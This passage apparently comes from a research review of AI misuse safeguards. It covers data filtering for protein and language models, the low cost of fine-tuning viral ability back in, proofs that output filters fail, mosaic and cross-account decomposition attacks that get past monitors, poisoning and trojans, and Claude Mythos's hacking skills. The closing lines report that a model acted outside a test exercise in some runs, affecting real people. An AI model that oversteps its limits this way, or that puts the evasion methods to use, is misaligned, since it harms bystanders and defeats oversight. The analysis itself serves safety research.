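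The averages also hide large differences between viruses. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in sequence prediction at 3 billion parameters. Rank correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses and by 0.018 for the influenza family. Filtering did the most damage where the unfiltered model was best, which makes sense because a filter can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that increasing the size of ESM models affects viral families unevenly.

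Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance. They also used only one architecture, and think filtering may work less well on models that can look up related proteins while making a prediction. On the other hand, the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped training at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2.

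### The cost of restoring viral performance

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed, for up to 5,000 steps and 1.3 billion tokens, or about 0.4% of the pretraining tokens. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the cost of recovery for models trained with the widest filter, at $4 per hour for a high-end chip. The costs are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

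| Parameters | Restoring sequence prediction | Restoring mutation ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Anyone planning a serious attack could easily afford even the highest figure, which overstates the cost for the viruses that matter most. The figures for sequence prediction from 150 million parameters upward come from bacteriophages and unclassified viruses. At 650 million parameters, restoring sequence prediction cost about $14 for that group, but only $4 to $6 for pathogens on official control lists and at most $2 for other viruses that infect humans.

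Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance. On a second set of 45 experiments with viral mutations, every fine-tuned model scored no more than 0.05 below its unfiltered counterpart in at least 43. The models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker.

These prices don't include finding and preparing the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data are public. That is an important difference from *Deep Ignorance*, where assembling a good dataset may cost an attacker far more than the computing.

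The compute needed to recover sequence prediction rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Larger models also needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens for recovery, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that the share of pretraining compute fell with size. The two results may be compatible, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. From 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the tokens needed for recovery rose two- to fivefold, while the parameter count rose 20-fold. If the pretraining data had grown in proportion to model size, the share could well have fallen here too.

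Harmless fine-tuning also restored some of the lost ability. The team trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its rank correlation on viral proteins it had not trained on rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate group of viral experiments, less similar to the first set, the training closed 33% of the gap. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles had left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The protein fine-tuning was much closer to the test, because it taught the model to rank mutations, a skill that partly carries over from other proteins to viral ones. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead.

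### Families left off the list

The narrower filters let Maiwald and colleagues test coverage directly. At 650 million parameters, they compared model performance on virus families that a filter had removed from the training data with performance on families it had left in. Performance dropped clearly on the removed families and hardly changed on the rest. Among the remaining families, the largest changes were in those with few test sequences, where the estimates are least reliable.

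This means a filter is unlikely to protect against dangers its developers didn't foresee. If they remove the virus families that infect humans from the training data and the next threat comes from a family they thought harmless, the model will perform about as well on that family as if they had filtered nothing. Developers could easily make this mistake, because a list of dangerous viruses includes only what virologists know about when they write it.

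But the same result is encouraging for a family that *is* on the list. The models needed data from a family to predict its proteins well, and learning from other viruses did not make up for missing data. If only a few laboratories can get the family's data, an attacker will find it hard to restore the missing ability.

Wei and colleagues examined how closely related two viruses must be for Evo 2's learning to carry over from one to the other. They fine-tuned the model on papillomaviruses and herpesviruses, each time leaving out one group for testing. When they left out a single species but included others from the same genus, the model predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. This took at most 50 steps, or less than an hour on one chip. When they left out a whole genus, the model learned much less. For the papillomaviruses, perplexity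 fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps but was still above the level for harmless DNA. For the herpesviruses, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement.

A filter or access rule that covers only one species would thus achieve little while data on its close relatives remain available, so covering the whole family has a better chance of working. Results from two kinds of model agree reasonably well, but they mostly concern predicting sequences. The ability to predict what a virus does may carry over more easily, as the partial recovery on mutations suggests.

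### Restricting the data

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that it may be necessary to control access to the models or to the data needed to train them for dangerous tasks. Controlling access to the models means giving up open weights, while controlling access to the data would let developers publish a filtered model and make it hard for others to train the missing capabilities into it.

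*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much each kind is likely to add to a model's dangerous abilities. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the general sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The higher levels cover data that connect viruses to traits such as the range of species they infect, how easily they spread and how well they evade immunity. Level 4 covers data on variants with enhanced traits from virus families likely to cause human pandemics.

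Controls become stricter with each level. For the most sensitive data, researchers would run their code in a secure computing environment and could take out only results that had passed a check. They could not export the weights of a model trained there on highly hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues also want governments to lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, since sharing data quickly can then save lives.

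They argue that such controls would make open release safer, because an attacker would lack the data needed for fine-tuning. The proposal assumes that a model's abilities stay close to the data it learned from. They acknowledge that the framework would need revision if models could generalise well enough from large amounts of limited data, and that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive.

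The family-level results support this assumption for predicting sequences, but less well for predicting the effects of mutations, where training on measurements of non-viral proteins recovered part of what filtering had removed. The more immediate problem is that the proposal covers newly created data, while Maiwald and colleagues restored their models for $80 using viral sequences that are already public. Controls on new data would not have raised that cost. They might still matter for measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, many of which nobody has made yet. Adding 13 sets of such viral measurements to the non-viral ones used in fine-tuning helped the largest filtered model somewhat, raising the share of the original mutation-ranking gap it closed from 63% to 82%.

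None of these experiments measured harm. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet translates a protein model's scores into biological risk. A filtered model that loses 0.124 of rank correlation is worse at a task that a weapons designer might find useful, but nobody knows whether this would stop a project, delay it or make no difference. The cost of recovery doesn't measure harm either, since the $80 restores the unfiltered model's performance, which for ESM-2 was modest to begin with.

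## Extrapolating to models larger than any tested

In both language and protein models, filtering had a larger effect on larger models, up to the largest size each team trained. Frontier systems take thousands of times more computing power to train than any of those models, so a developer who relies on this trend is extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested.

### The compute gap

Training compute is a better measure of the gap between tested and frontier models than parameter count. At six operations per parameter per token, training the 5-billion-parameter modular model on 99.4 billion tokens took about 3.0 × 10²¹ operations. Training each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² operations.

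AI companies rarely disclose how much computation they use to train their models, but Anthropic gave a rough figure in December 2026. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure covers later training as well as pretraining, and many of the models used "considerably less" (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" models.

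At the upper end, the research group Epoch AI estimates about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. At the lower end, Anthropic has proposed since June that regulation of large developers should start at 10²⁵ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The table shows how many times larger each figure is than the computing used for the largest model in each filtering study.

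| Largest model in the study | Operations | Gap to 10²⁵ | Gap to 10²⁶ | Gap to 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 26,000 | 260,000 | 2.4 million |
| Roland and colleagues, 5 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 3,400 | 34,000 | 320,000 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion (proteins) | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 1,800 | 18,000 | 170,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 440 | 4,400 | 41,000 |

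Frontier systems are trained with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much compute as the 5-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models, depending on the frontier system. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a 4,400-fold gap corresponds to almost six years of growth and a 34,000-fold gap to about seven.

Roland and colleagues' modular series covered a 10,000-fold range of compute, which is unusually wide for a safety experiment. But reaching 10²⁶ operations would mean extending the trend over an even wider range.

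The gap in ability is probably wider than the gap in compute. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so each operation now achieves more. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some of these improvements do little for small models, or even hurt them, but help large ones more. A small experiment may therefore leave out techniques that matter a great deal at the frontier.

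Most measurements in the series are also of loss after pretraining. Kaplan notes that this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Even a perfect forecast of a filtered model's loss would leave out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

### Why the series seem to disagree

In every series, filtering opened a wider gap in larger models, but the results seem to conflict on how hard that gap is to close. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that recovery took a smaller share of pretraining compute as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger share of pretraining tokens, and they describe this as contrary to the earlier finding. Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored less of the lost ability in larger models.

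The pretraining budgets matter much more to the difference than the use of compute in one study and tokens in the other, since only Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text. The choice of unit doesn't explain the difference because training on a token takes about as many operations in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so 1% of the tokens is also about 1% of the compute.

Suppose that a model ten times as large needs twice as much fine-tuning text to recover. If its pretraining text also grew tenfold, the share needed for recovery falls to a fifth of what it was. If the pretraining text stayed the same, the share doubles. The same behaviour can therefore produce both results. More generally, suppose the text needed for recovery grows with model size like this:

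fine-tuning tokens = k × (parameters)ᵃ

Here k is a constant, and a sets how quickly the requirement grows. The share falls under the first budget when a is below 1, and rises under the second when a is above 0. The protein results, from models of 150 million to 3 billion parameters, put a between about 0.2 and 0.5. If pretraining text had grown in proportion to model size, the share would therefore have fallen to between a tenth and a quarter of its starting value. This assumes that recovery would have needed no more fine-tuning text than before. That may be wrong, because longer pretraining also widened the gap that fine-tuning had to close.

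Roland and colleagues fine-tuned models of every size on the same half a million tokens of text. Their scores imply that this more than closed the gap to an ordinary model at 50 million parameters, but closed just over half of it at 200 million, 18% at 800 million and 5% at 5 billion. We would expect this decline if larger models need more text to close the gap.

One rule could thus account for all three results: larger models need more fine-tuning text to recover, but the amount grows more slowly than the model. This is plausible but not established. A falling share of pretraining compute would also be consistent with larger models needing less in absolute terms, and an attacker has to find and pay for the absolute amount. Even the protein results are unclear at the top of the range, between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, where the measurements are consistent with the text needed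 falling by a quarter or rising by two fifths.

Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from less text, because they learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster per step, but they also started further behind the unfiltered model, and this had the greater effect. An attacker who needs only a certain level of skill, and not everything the unfiltered model could do, may not have to close the whole gap, so the faster learning could matter more in that case.

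### An illustrative projection

The protein study is the only one of the three that gives recovery costs in a form that is easy to extend. It measures them in exaFLOPs, each of which is 10¹⁸ operations. Restoring sequence prediction took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. If cost grows as a power of model size, two of these measurements are enough to calculate the exponent:

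exponent = log(cost ratio) / log(size ratio)

Doubling a model's size doubles the cost if the exponent is 1 and quadruples it if the exponent is 2. The exponent is between 1.5 and 1.9 from 150 million to 650 million parameters, and between 0.7 and 1.2 from 650 million to 3 billion. These ranges don't overlap, so a single power law doesn't fit even the three sizes measured.

The table extends the costs to a trillion parameters anyway, to illustrate the uncertainty. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Each projection starts from the compute measured at 3 billion parameters and uses the same chip price and efficiency as Maiwald and colleagues. The second row uses the compute they needed to restore mutation ranking, which was 0.6 to 1.2 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters and 4.8 to 7.1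 at 3 billion.

| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Projected exaFLOPs | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence prediction, 650 million to 3 billion | 0.7 to 1.2 | 960 to 20,000 | $3,200 to $65,000 |
| Mutation ranking, 650 million to 3 billion | 0.9 to 1.6 | 930 to 85,000 | $3,100 to $280,000 |
| Sequence prediction, 150 million to 650 million | 1.5 to 1.9 | 97,000 to 1.4 million | $320,000 to $4.5 million |

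The first row is the most natural choice because it uses the largest models and the main measure, but its upper figure is still 20 times its lower one. Across all three rows, the figures vary by a factor of more than a thousand, from $3,000, which a hobbyist could afford, to $4.5 million, which would deter nearly everyone except companies, states and well-funded groups.

These figures are not forecasts, because the team trained each model only once and scored the 3-billion-parameter model at only four points during recovery. The projection also depends on a trillion-parameter language model behaving like a small protein model, and it leaves out the cost of finding suitable data. Still, even the highest figure is only about 1% of the computing needed to pretrain the trillion-parameter model, so recovery could be expensive in dollars and still cost far less than building the model.

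### A scaling trend that reversed

All of these projections assume that the trend will continue in the same direction, but other trends in language models have reversed. In 2022, a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Jason Wei, Najoung Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much computing as any in the contest. Performance still declined steadily on only four of the tasks. On six others, it fell up to a certain model size and then rose.

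The proposed explanation is that some tasks contain an easier task that distracts models. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easier task instead of the intended one, and the largest models do the intended one. Performance on some tasks began to improve again with only five times as much computing, and the contest's results gave little indication of which tasks those would be.

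Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might follow a similar U-shaped curve. A filter's effect might grow with model size, then shrink once models are capable enough to acquire the missing ability in some other way.

### Learning from what slips through

No filter catches everything, and a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few relevant documents it misses. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an early case. It was trained on English documents with occasional snippets of French, and its developers, including Radford, found that it had picked up some basic French.

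The amount of missed text also grows with the training data. The first stage of the *Deep Ignorance* filter caught 98% of the relevant documents. Suppose a filter misses 2% of the text on a subject, and the subject makes up 0.25% of the data, as each sensitive subject did in the modular experiments. A training set of 99.4 billion tokens would then contain about 5 million tokens of missed text. A training set of 18 trillion tokens, about right for 10²⁶ operations, would contain about 900 million, roughly three times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attacks on a filtered model. This comparison may make filtering look worse than it is, since text scattered through pretraining probably teaches less than the same text in a concentrated dose, and specialist literature may not grow as fast as the rest of the data.

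A filter that always misses the same share of dangerous text lets more of it through as training data grows. The effect on a model depends on whether it responds to the amount of such text or to its share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied a related question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted documents in the pretraining data that taught models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If dangerous knowledge worked the same way, the filter would become less effective as training data grew.

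But the researchers wrote all the planted documents to teach the same simple association. Documents that a filter misses by accident cover many different facts, most of which appear only a few times. The poisoning result shows that a small share of the data can matter in a large model, but it is weak evidence that a model could learn a whole scientific subject from such a small share.

### Working out what is missing

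A large model might also infer facts that no document in its training data states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing those examples again or reasoning in writing. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, and the ability was least reliable in small models, a pattern that tests on small filtered models would miss.

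Later work gives reasons for caution. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that in many such experiments, fine-tuning had in effect given the model a constant push towards one concept, which is much simpler than assembling a chain of evidence. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models pairs of made-up facts in separate documents. The models failed to combine the facts when they had to answer immediately, but succeeded when they could reason in writing first.

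Current frontier systems reason in writing, often at length. Tillman (2026) writes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models keep improving when they spend more computing on a task than they ever did in training, and argues that this makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities. A filtered model that fails such a test with a small reasoning budget might pass with a larger one, and a person who has the weights can choose the budget. Search tools can add to the problem by supplying the text that filtering removed.

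Rathi and Radford think filtering would be useful even then, because a model that has to work out a forbidden subject step by step leaves a long written trail, which makes it easier for a separate classifier to detect misuse. In an online discussion of the modular method, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues similarly argue that the developer of a closed model could watch for large amounts of virology text in a user's requests. Neither kind of monitoring protects an open-weight model, because the user decides whether to run the classifier. Only their other point still applies to open-weight models, which is that a model without the knowledge has to use extra computing to rebuild it. This is a real obstacle, but no one has measured how large it is or how quickly it shrinks as models improve.

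### Labels for the strongest model

Filters depend on labels, and so far researchers have used labelling models far more capable than the ones they were training. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to help label data for models of at most 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that such a capability gap becomes harder to find as models grow. The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its training data.

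An older model can probably label text on broad subjects well enough, because recognizing that a page is about virology takes much less skill than doing virology. Texts that improve a dangerous ability without obviously belonging to the subject are harder to label. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies related knowledge, which is only a proxy for what improves the ability. A larger model may also learn more from text whose relevance the labelling model can't detect.

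Cheaper labels may not fully solve the problem either. Rathi and Radford trained some token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents. The resulting filters were only slightly worse overall than filters based on token-level labels, but they scaled less well. A developer who compared the two on small models could underestimate the difference on larger ones.

### Grounds for expecting the trend to continue

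The main reason to expect larger filtered models to fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts is that this has happened in every series so far, with different filters, subjects and kinds of model. Roland and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more from subject-specific facts, which also makes sense. In the medical series, loss on medical text fell more slowly with added computing for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. The gap will keep widening as long as both rates hold.

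Reasoning also can't replace every kind of missing information. A model might derive a general principle from related subjects, but not the result of an unpublished experiment or an arbitrary detail that someone had to measure. The protein models, for example, didn't learn to predict a missing virus family well from the remaining families. Filtering is therefore most likely to keep working where a harm depends on many specific facts and the relevant documents are easy to recognize.

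Less encouragingly, the average score on removed subjects in the modular series fell from 0.67 to 0.54 between 50 million and 200 million parameters, but only from 0.43 to 0.42 between 2 billion and 5 billion. Each of the two largest sizes had one training run, so the smaller drop could be chance or the start of a plateau. It seems reasonable to expect the trend to continue in the same direction for models with ten or perhaps a hundred times the compute. The size of the trend is much less certain, and a specific figure such as the 7,000-fold slowdown shouldn't be applied to a frontier system.

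A larger experiment would help more than further analysis of the same small models. Rathi and Radford call for scaling studies beyond 7 billion parameters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 5.9 × 10²³ operations and cost roughly $2 million at the price Maiwald and colleagues assumed, so a filtered and an unfiltered copy would cost about $4 million. On a logarithmic scale, these models would be halfway between the modular series and 10²⁶ operations. Researchers could use them to test whether written reasoning restores what filtering removed.

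## Misuse that nobody put on the list

A safeguard can work at any model size and still miss a harm that no one thought of. Henderson and colleagues designed task blocking for a known harm. Filtered protein models stayed about as good as before on virus families that the filter did not cover. A more careful developer would leave fewer gaps, but there are good reasons to think that no list of harms can be complete.

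### Judging outputs by their meaning

Many filters work from a description of what a text means, such as "instructions for illegal acts", instead of a list of banned words. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no such filter can be right every time.

They begin with requests and answers that contain computer programs. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, states that no general procedure can decide whether any given program's behaviour has a particular property, unless every program has that property or none does. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete a user's files. Take any other program, P, and write a new one that runs P in isolation and deletes the files when P finishes. The new program deletes the files only if P stops, so the checker could tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved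 impossible in 1936.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory and a checker that has to handle every possible program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. But they point out that antivirus makers still struggle to work out what an unfamiliar program does, especially when its author is trying to hide it.

Their second argument covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can write its answer in a code chosen by the user, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the reader can decode it. For any forbidden text x and permitted text y, some code turns x into y. A filter can't distinguish y itself from x in code, so to block x, it must also block y. Since y could be any permitted text, the filter can only allow everything or block everything.

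The proof is valid, but it depends on requiring certainty. A code that turns one specific forbidden text into a pancake recipe is useless to someone who doesn't have the text, because writing the code requires it. That person needs a general-purpose code, whose output usually looks like gibberish. A filter can refuse gibberish, though this inconveniences some honest users. The proof also doesn't cover filters that read the request and answer together, and neither argument covers filters that read the model's internal signals.

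### Permitted pieces and forbidden wholes

A third argument in the same paper matters more for lists of harms. In what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompting, a person asks for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and puts them together elsewhere. A letter in the style of a bank, a web form and a reminder email are all everyday requests, but together they could make a scam. The paper writes the forbidden whole as

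w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that combines them. The filter sees the pieces one at a time and never sees S.

Listing the harmful combinations would not solve this. A stock of 1,000 pieces has about 166 million possible combinations of three, and most of them are harmless. Blocking the pieces would make the model useless to people who want them for ordinary reasons.

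However, an attacker has to know S. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, as Glukhov and colleagues note, but a model that supplies the letters doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to arrange them. Mosaic prompting is therefore most useful to people who already know a good deal. That may change if models can also supply the structure. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) reports experiments in which recovery of a forbidden result from scattered pieces could improve as models became more capable, but it does not establish how often anyone does this in practice.

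A misuser can also split a task between different models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier work in which a well-behaved frontier model did the difficult but harmless parts of a task and a weak model did the easy but malicious parts. Together they produced results that neither produced alone. A small open-weight model could do the malicious parts even if it has no dangerous ability of its own, and a developer who tests it only by itself would miss this risk.

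A hosted service that remembers earlier requests can detect a harmful task requested in pieces if it knows which requests belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who use accounts that the service can't connect. They assembled 91 tasks that models refuse when asked outright, along with 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. All ten monitoring policies they tested either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many innocent requests.

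The problem arose even though the forbidden tasks in this experiment came from a complete, fixed list. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence needs something extra, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot impose any of these on people running their own copies.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

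A filter normally has to use much less compute than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that this difference can make the filter fail. Its main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long computation to open. If a harmful request is inside such a puzzle, a model that computes for long enough can open it and comply. A much faster filter can't even detect that the puzzle contains a request.

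They proved that, if time-lock puzzles exist, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there are a model and a source of harmful prompts for it that together defeat every such filter. A related proof covers filters on the model's answers, even filters that run for longer than the model, but it applies only where judging the harm in an answer is very hard.

These proofs show that such models can exist, but not that any real model behaves like this. Ball and colleagues call their models' behaviour contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a system built on the Ethereum blockchain. Their conclusion that safety can't be achieved with filters outside the model is right if "safety" means a guarantee, but too strong as a description of how well today's filters work.

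Some measurements are less extreme. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested filters on a range of open-weight and hosted models. Using more computing power for filtering reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate always levelled off above zero.

None of this matters much if a safeguard only has to make misuse harder. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that doing so is worthwhile in itself, because most realistic attackers have limited resources. This is convincing for a hosted service, where every attacker has to get past the filter separately and may lose an account trying. It is less convincing for published weights, since one group can do the work once and give the result away.

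### Training against failures nobody named

A developer could try to avoid needing a list of misuses by training a model to resist failures in general. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) tests one way to do this. Ordinary adversarial training searches for small changes to the input that make a model fail, then trains the model to respond correctly despite them. Latent adversarial training instead changes the signals inside the network. An internal signal can represent a concept that many different inputs would activate, so changing it may reveal failures that nobody has found an input to trigger.

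The training solves this problem:

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with the size of δ at most ε

Here f is the first part of the network, g is the rest, and θ is the weights of both. x is an input, y is the correct output, L is the loss, and δ is a disturbance no larger than ε. The inner step finds the disturbance that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that disturbance. Ordinary adversarial training would use f(x + δ) instead of f(x) + δ.

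To create failures that the training would not cover, Casper and colleagues planted trojans, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. They then trained the model on data without the triggers. They also tested the classifiers against kinds of attack that they had left out of training.

Latent training did best on images. It improved the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and robustness to 18 held-out kinds of attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Its advantage was 68% for trojans triggered by a pasted patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features of a picture. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, its advantage was about 1%. With Llama-2-7B-chat, the largest model tested, latent training removed trojans better on one dataset and ordinary adversarial training removed them better on the other. Some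 settings of each method made a trojan more entrenched.

Protection extended to attacks and triggers held out of training, though unevenly. It may not extend to a harm held out of training. In the classification tests, the researchers didn't tell the model how it would be attacked, but they did supply the correct answer (y in the formula). A developer can't supply that answer for a harm they have never thought of.

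The chat experiment came closer. Its last round of training used only acceptable answers, and on one of two datasets latent training suppressed unacceptable text better than ordinary adversarial training. But the researchers had just fine-tuned the model on 10,000 unacceptable examples. Deeb and Roger found that recently fine-tuned material is easier to erase, so this may have been an easy case. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. They also weren't trying to stop people who can change a model's internals, which anyone with the weights can do.

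The RepNoise experiment is still the more direct test of whether protection extends to harms left out of training. Protection did extend to those harms, but only when they came from the same dataset as the training data.

Later work has partly returned to specifying harms in advance. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a successor method that directs the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours. This makes sense for harms that a developer can foresee, but it gives up the original aim of protecting against those that nobody foresaw.

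The developer could instead list what is allowed. Glukhov and colleagues consider limiting a model to approved inputs and outputs, so that the developer could in principle check every combination, but such a model would be little more than a large lookup table. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the developer chooses the abilities a model should have and collects training data only for those. This would exclude unforeseen harms by default. But nobody can list every useful ability either, so Siddiqui and colleagues expect developers to fall back on the most general ones, which can also be harmful.

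### Specialised knowledge and general skill

Even a complete list of harms would be of limited use if developers could not separate the abilities behind those harms from the ones people want a model to have. Filtering works best on harms that depend on a fairly small and recognisable literature, as in some parts of biology, chemistry and nuclear physics. Hacking, fraud and persuasion depend mostly on programming, writing and planning, the skills most customers pay for.

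Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest case so far. In its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release largely because of the model's cybersecurity skills. It instead gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. If that is right, leaving security tasks out of training was not enough to prevent the ability.

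Outsiders can't fully check this account because the system card describes the training data only as a mix of public web text, other public and private datasets, and text written by models, with no breakdown by subject. Even if a model never trained on security tasks, its public web data presumably included a lot of text about security, unless someone removed it. The case is still good evidence that hacking ability can grow without anyone aiming for it. Anthropic would have to train a second Mythos without security texts to find out how much of the ability would remain.

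One of the model's discoveries does support Anthropic's account. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If nobody had noticed the flaw before, no training document could have described it, and the model had to work it out from the code. A training data filter can't remove that code, because the user supplies it with the request.

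Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the size of the jump. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a previously described flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

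The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a code library that people had already checked very thoroughly, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

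Epoch AI's result for exploiting flaws matches the concerns of Anthropic's own researchers. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks worried them most. Still, its scores were surprising mainly because they came early. The earlier trend pointed to similar scores by about November 2026. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also describes Mythos as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

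The distinction between knowledge and skill also applies in biology and chemistry. In the system card, Anthropic uses separate thresholds for help with making known weapons and help with making new ones that could do far more damage. It found it hard to say whether Mythos had crossed the first threshold, and applied strong safeguards in case it had. It judged that Mythos had not crossed the second, because the model was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing between hypotheses.

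These limitations are all in general skills that developers are working hard to improve. Filtering out facts about known weapons would do little to stop later models from overcoming these limitations. The evidence that filtering works on biological knowledge therefore applies better to known weapons than to new ones.

### What developers had on their lists

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the Mythos system card assesses four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and the automation of research in important fields. Cyberattacks are not a separate entry, although they mattered most to the decision not to release the model generally. According to a footnote, that decision did not come from the policy's requirements.

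But Anthropic had been testing earlier models on hacking exercises, and staff noticed the change because they tested for more than the policy covered. A developer can monitor much more than its formal commitments list.

The second case involved Mythos 5, a later model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

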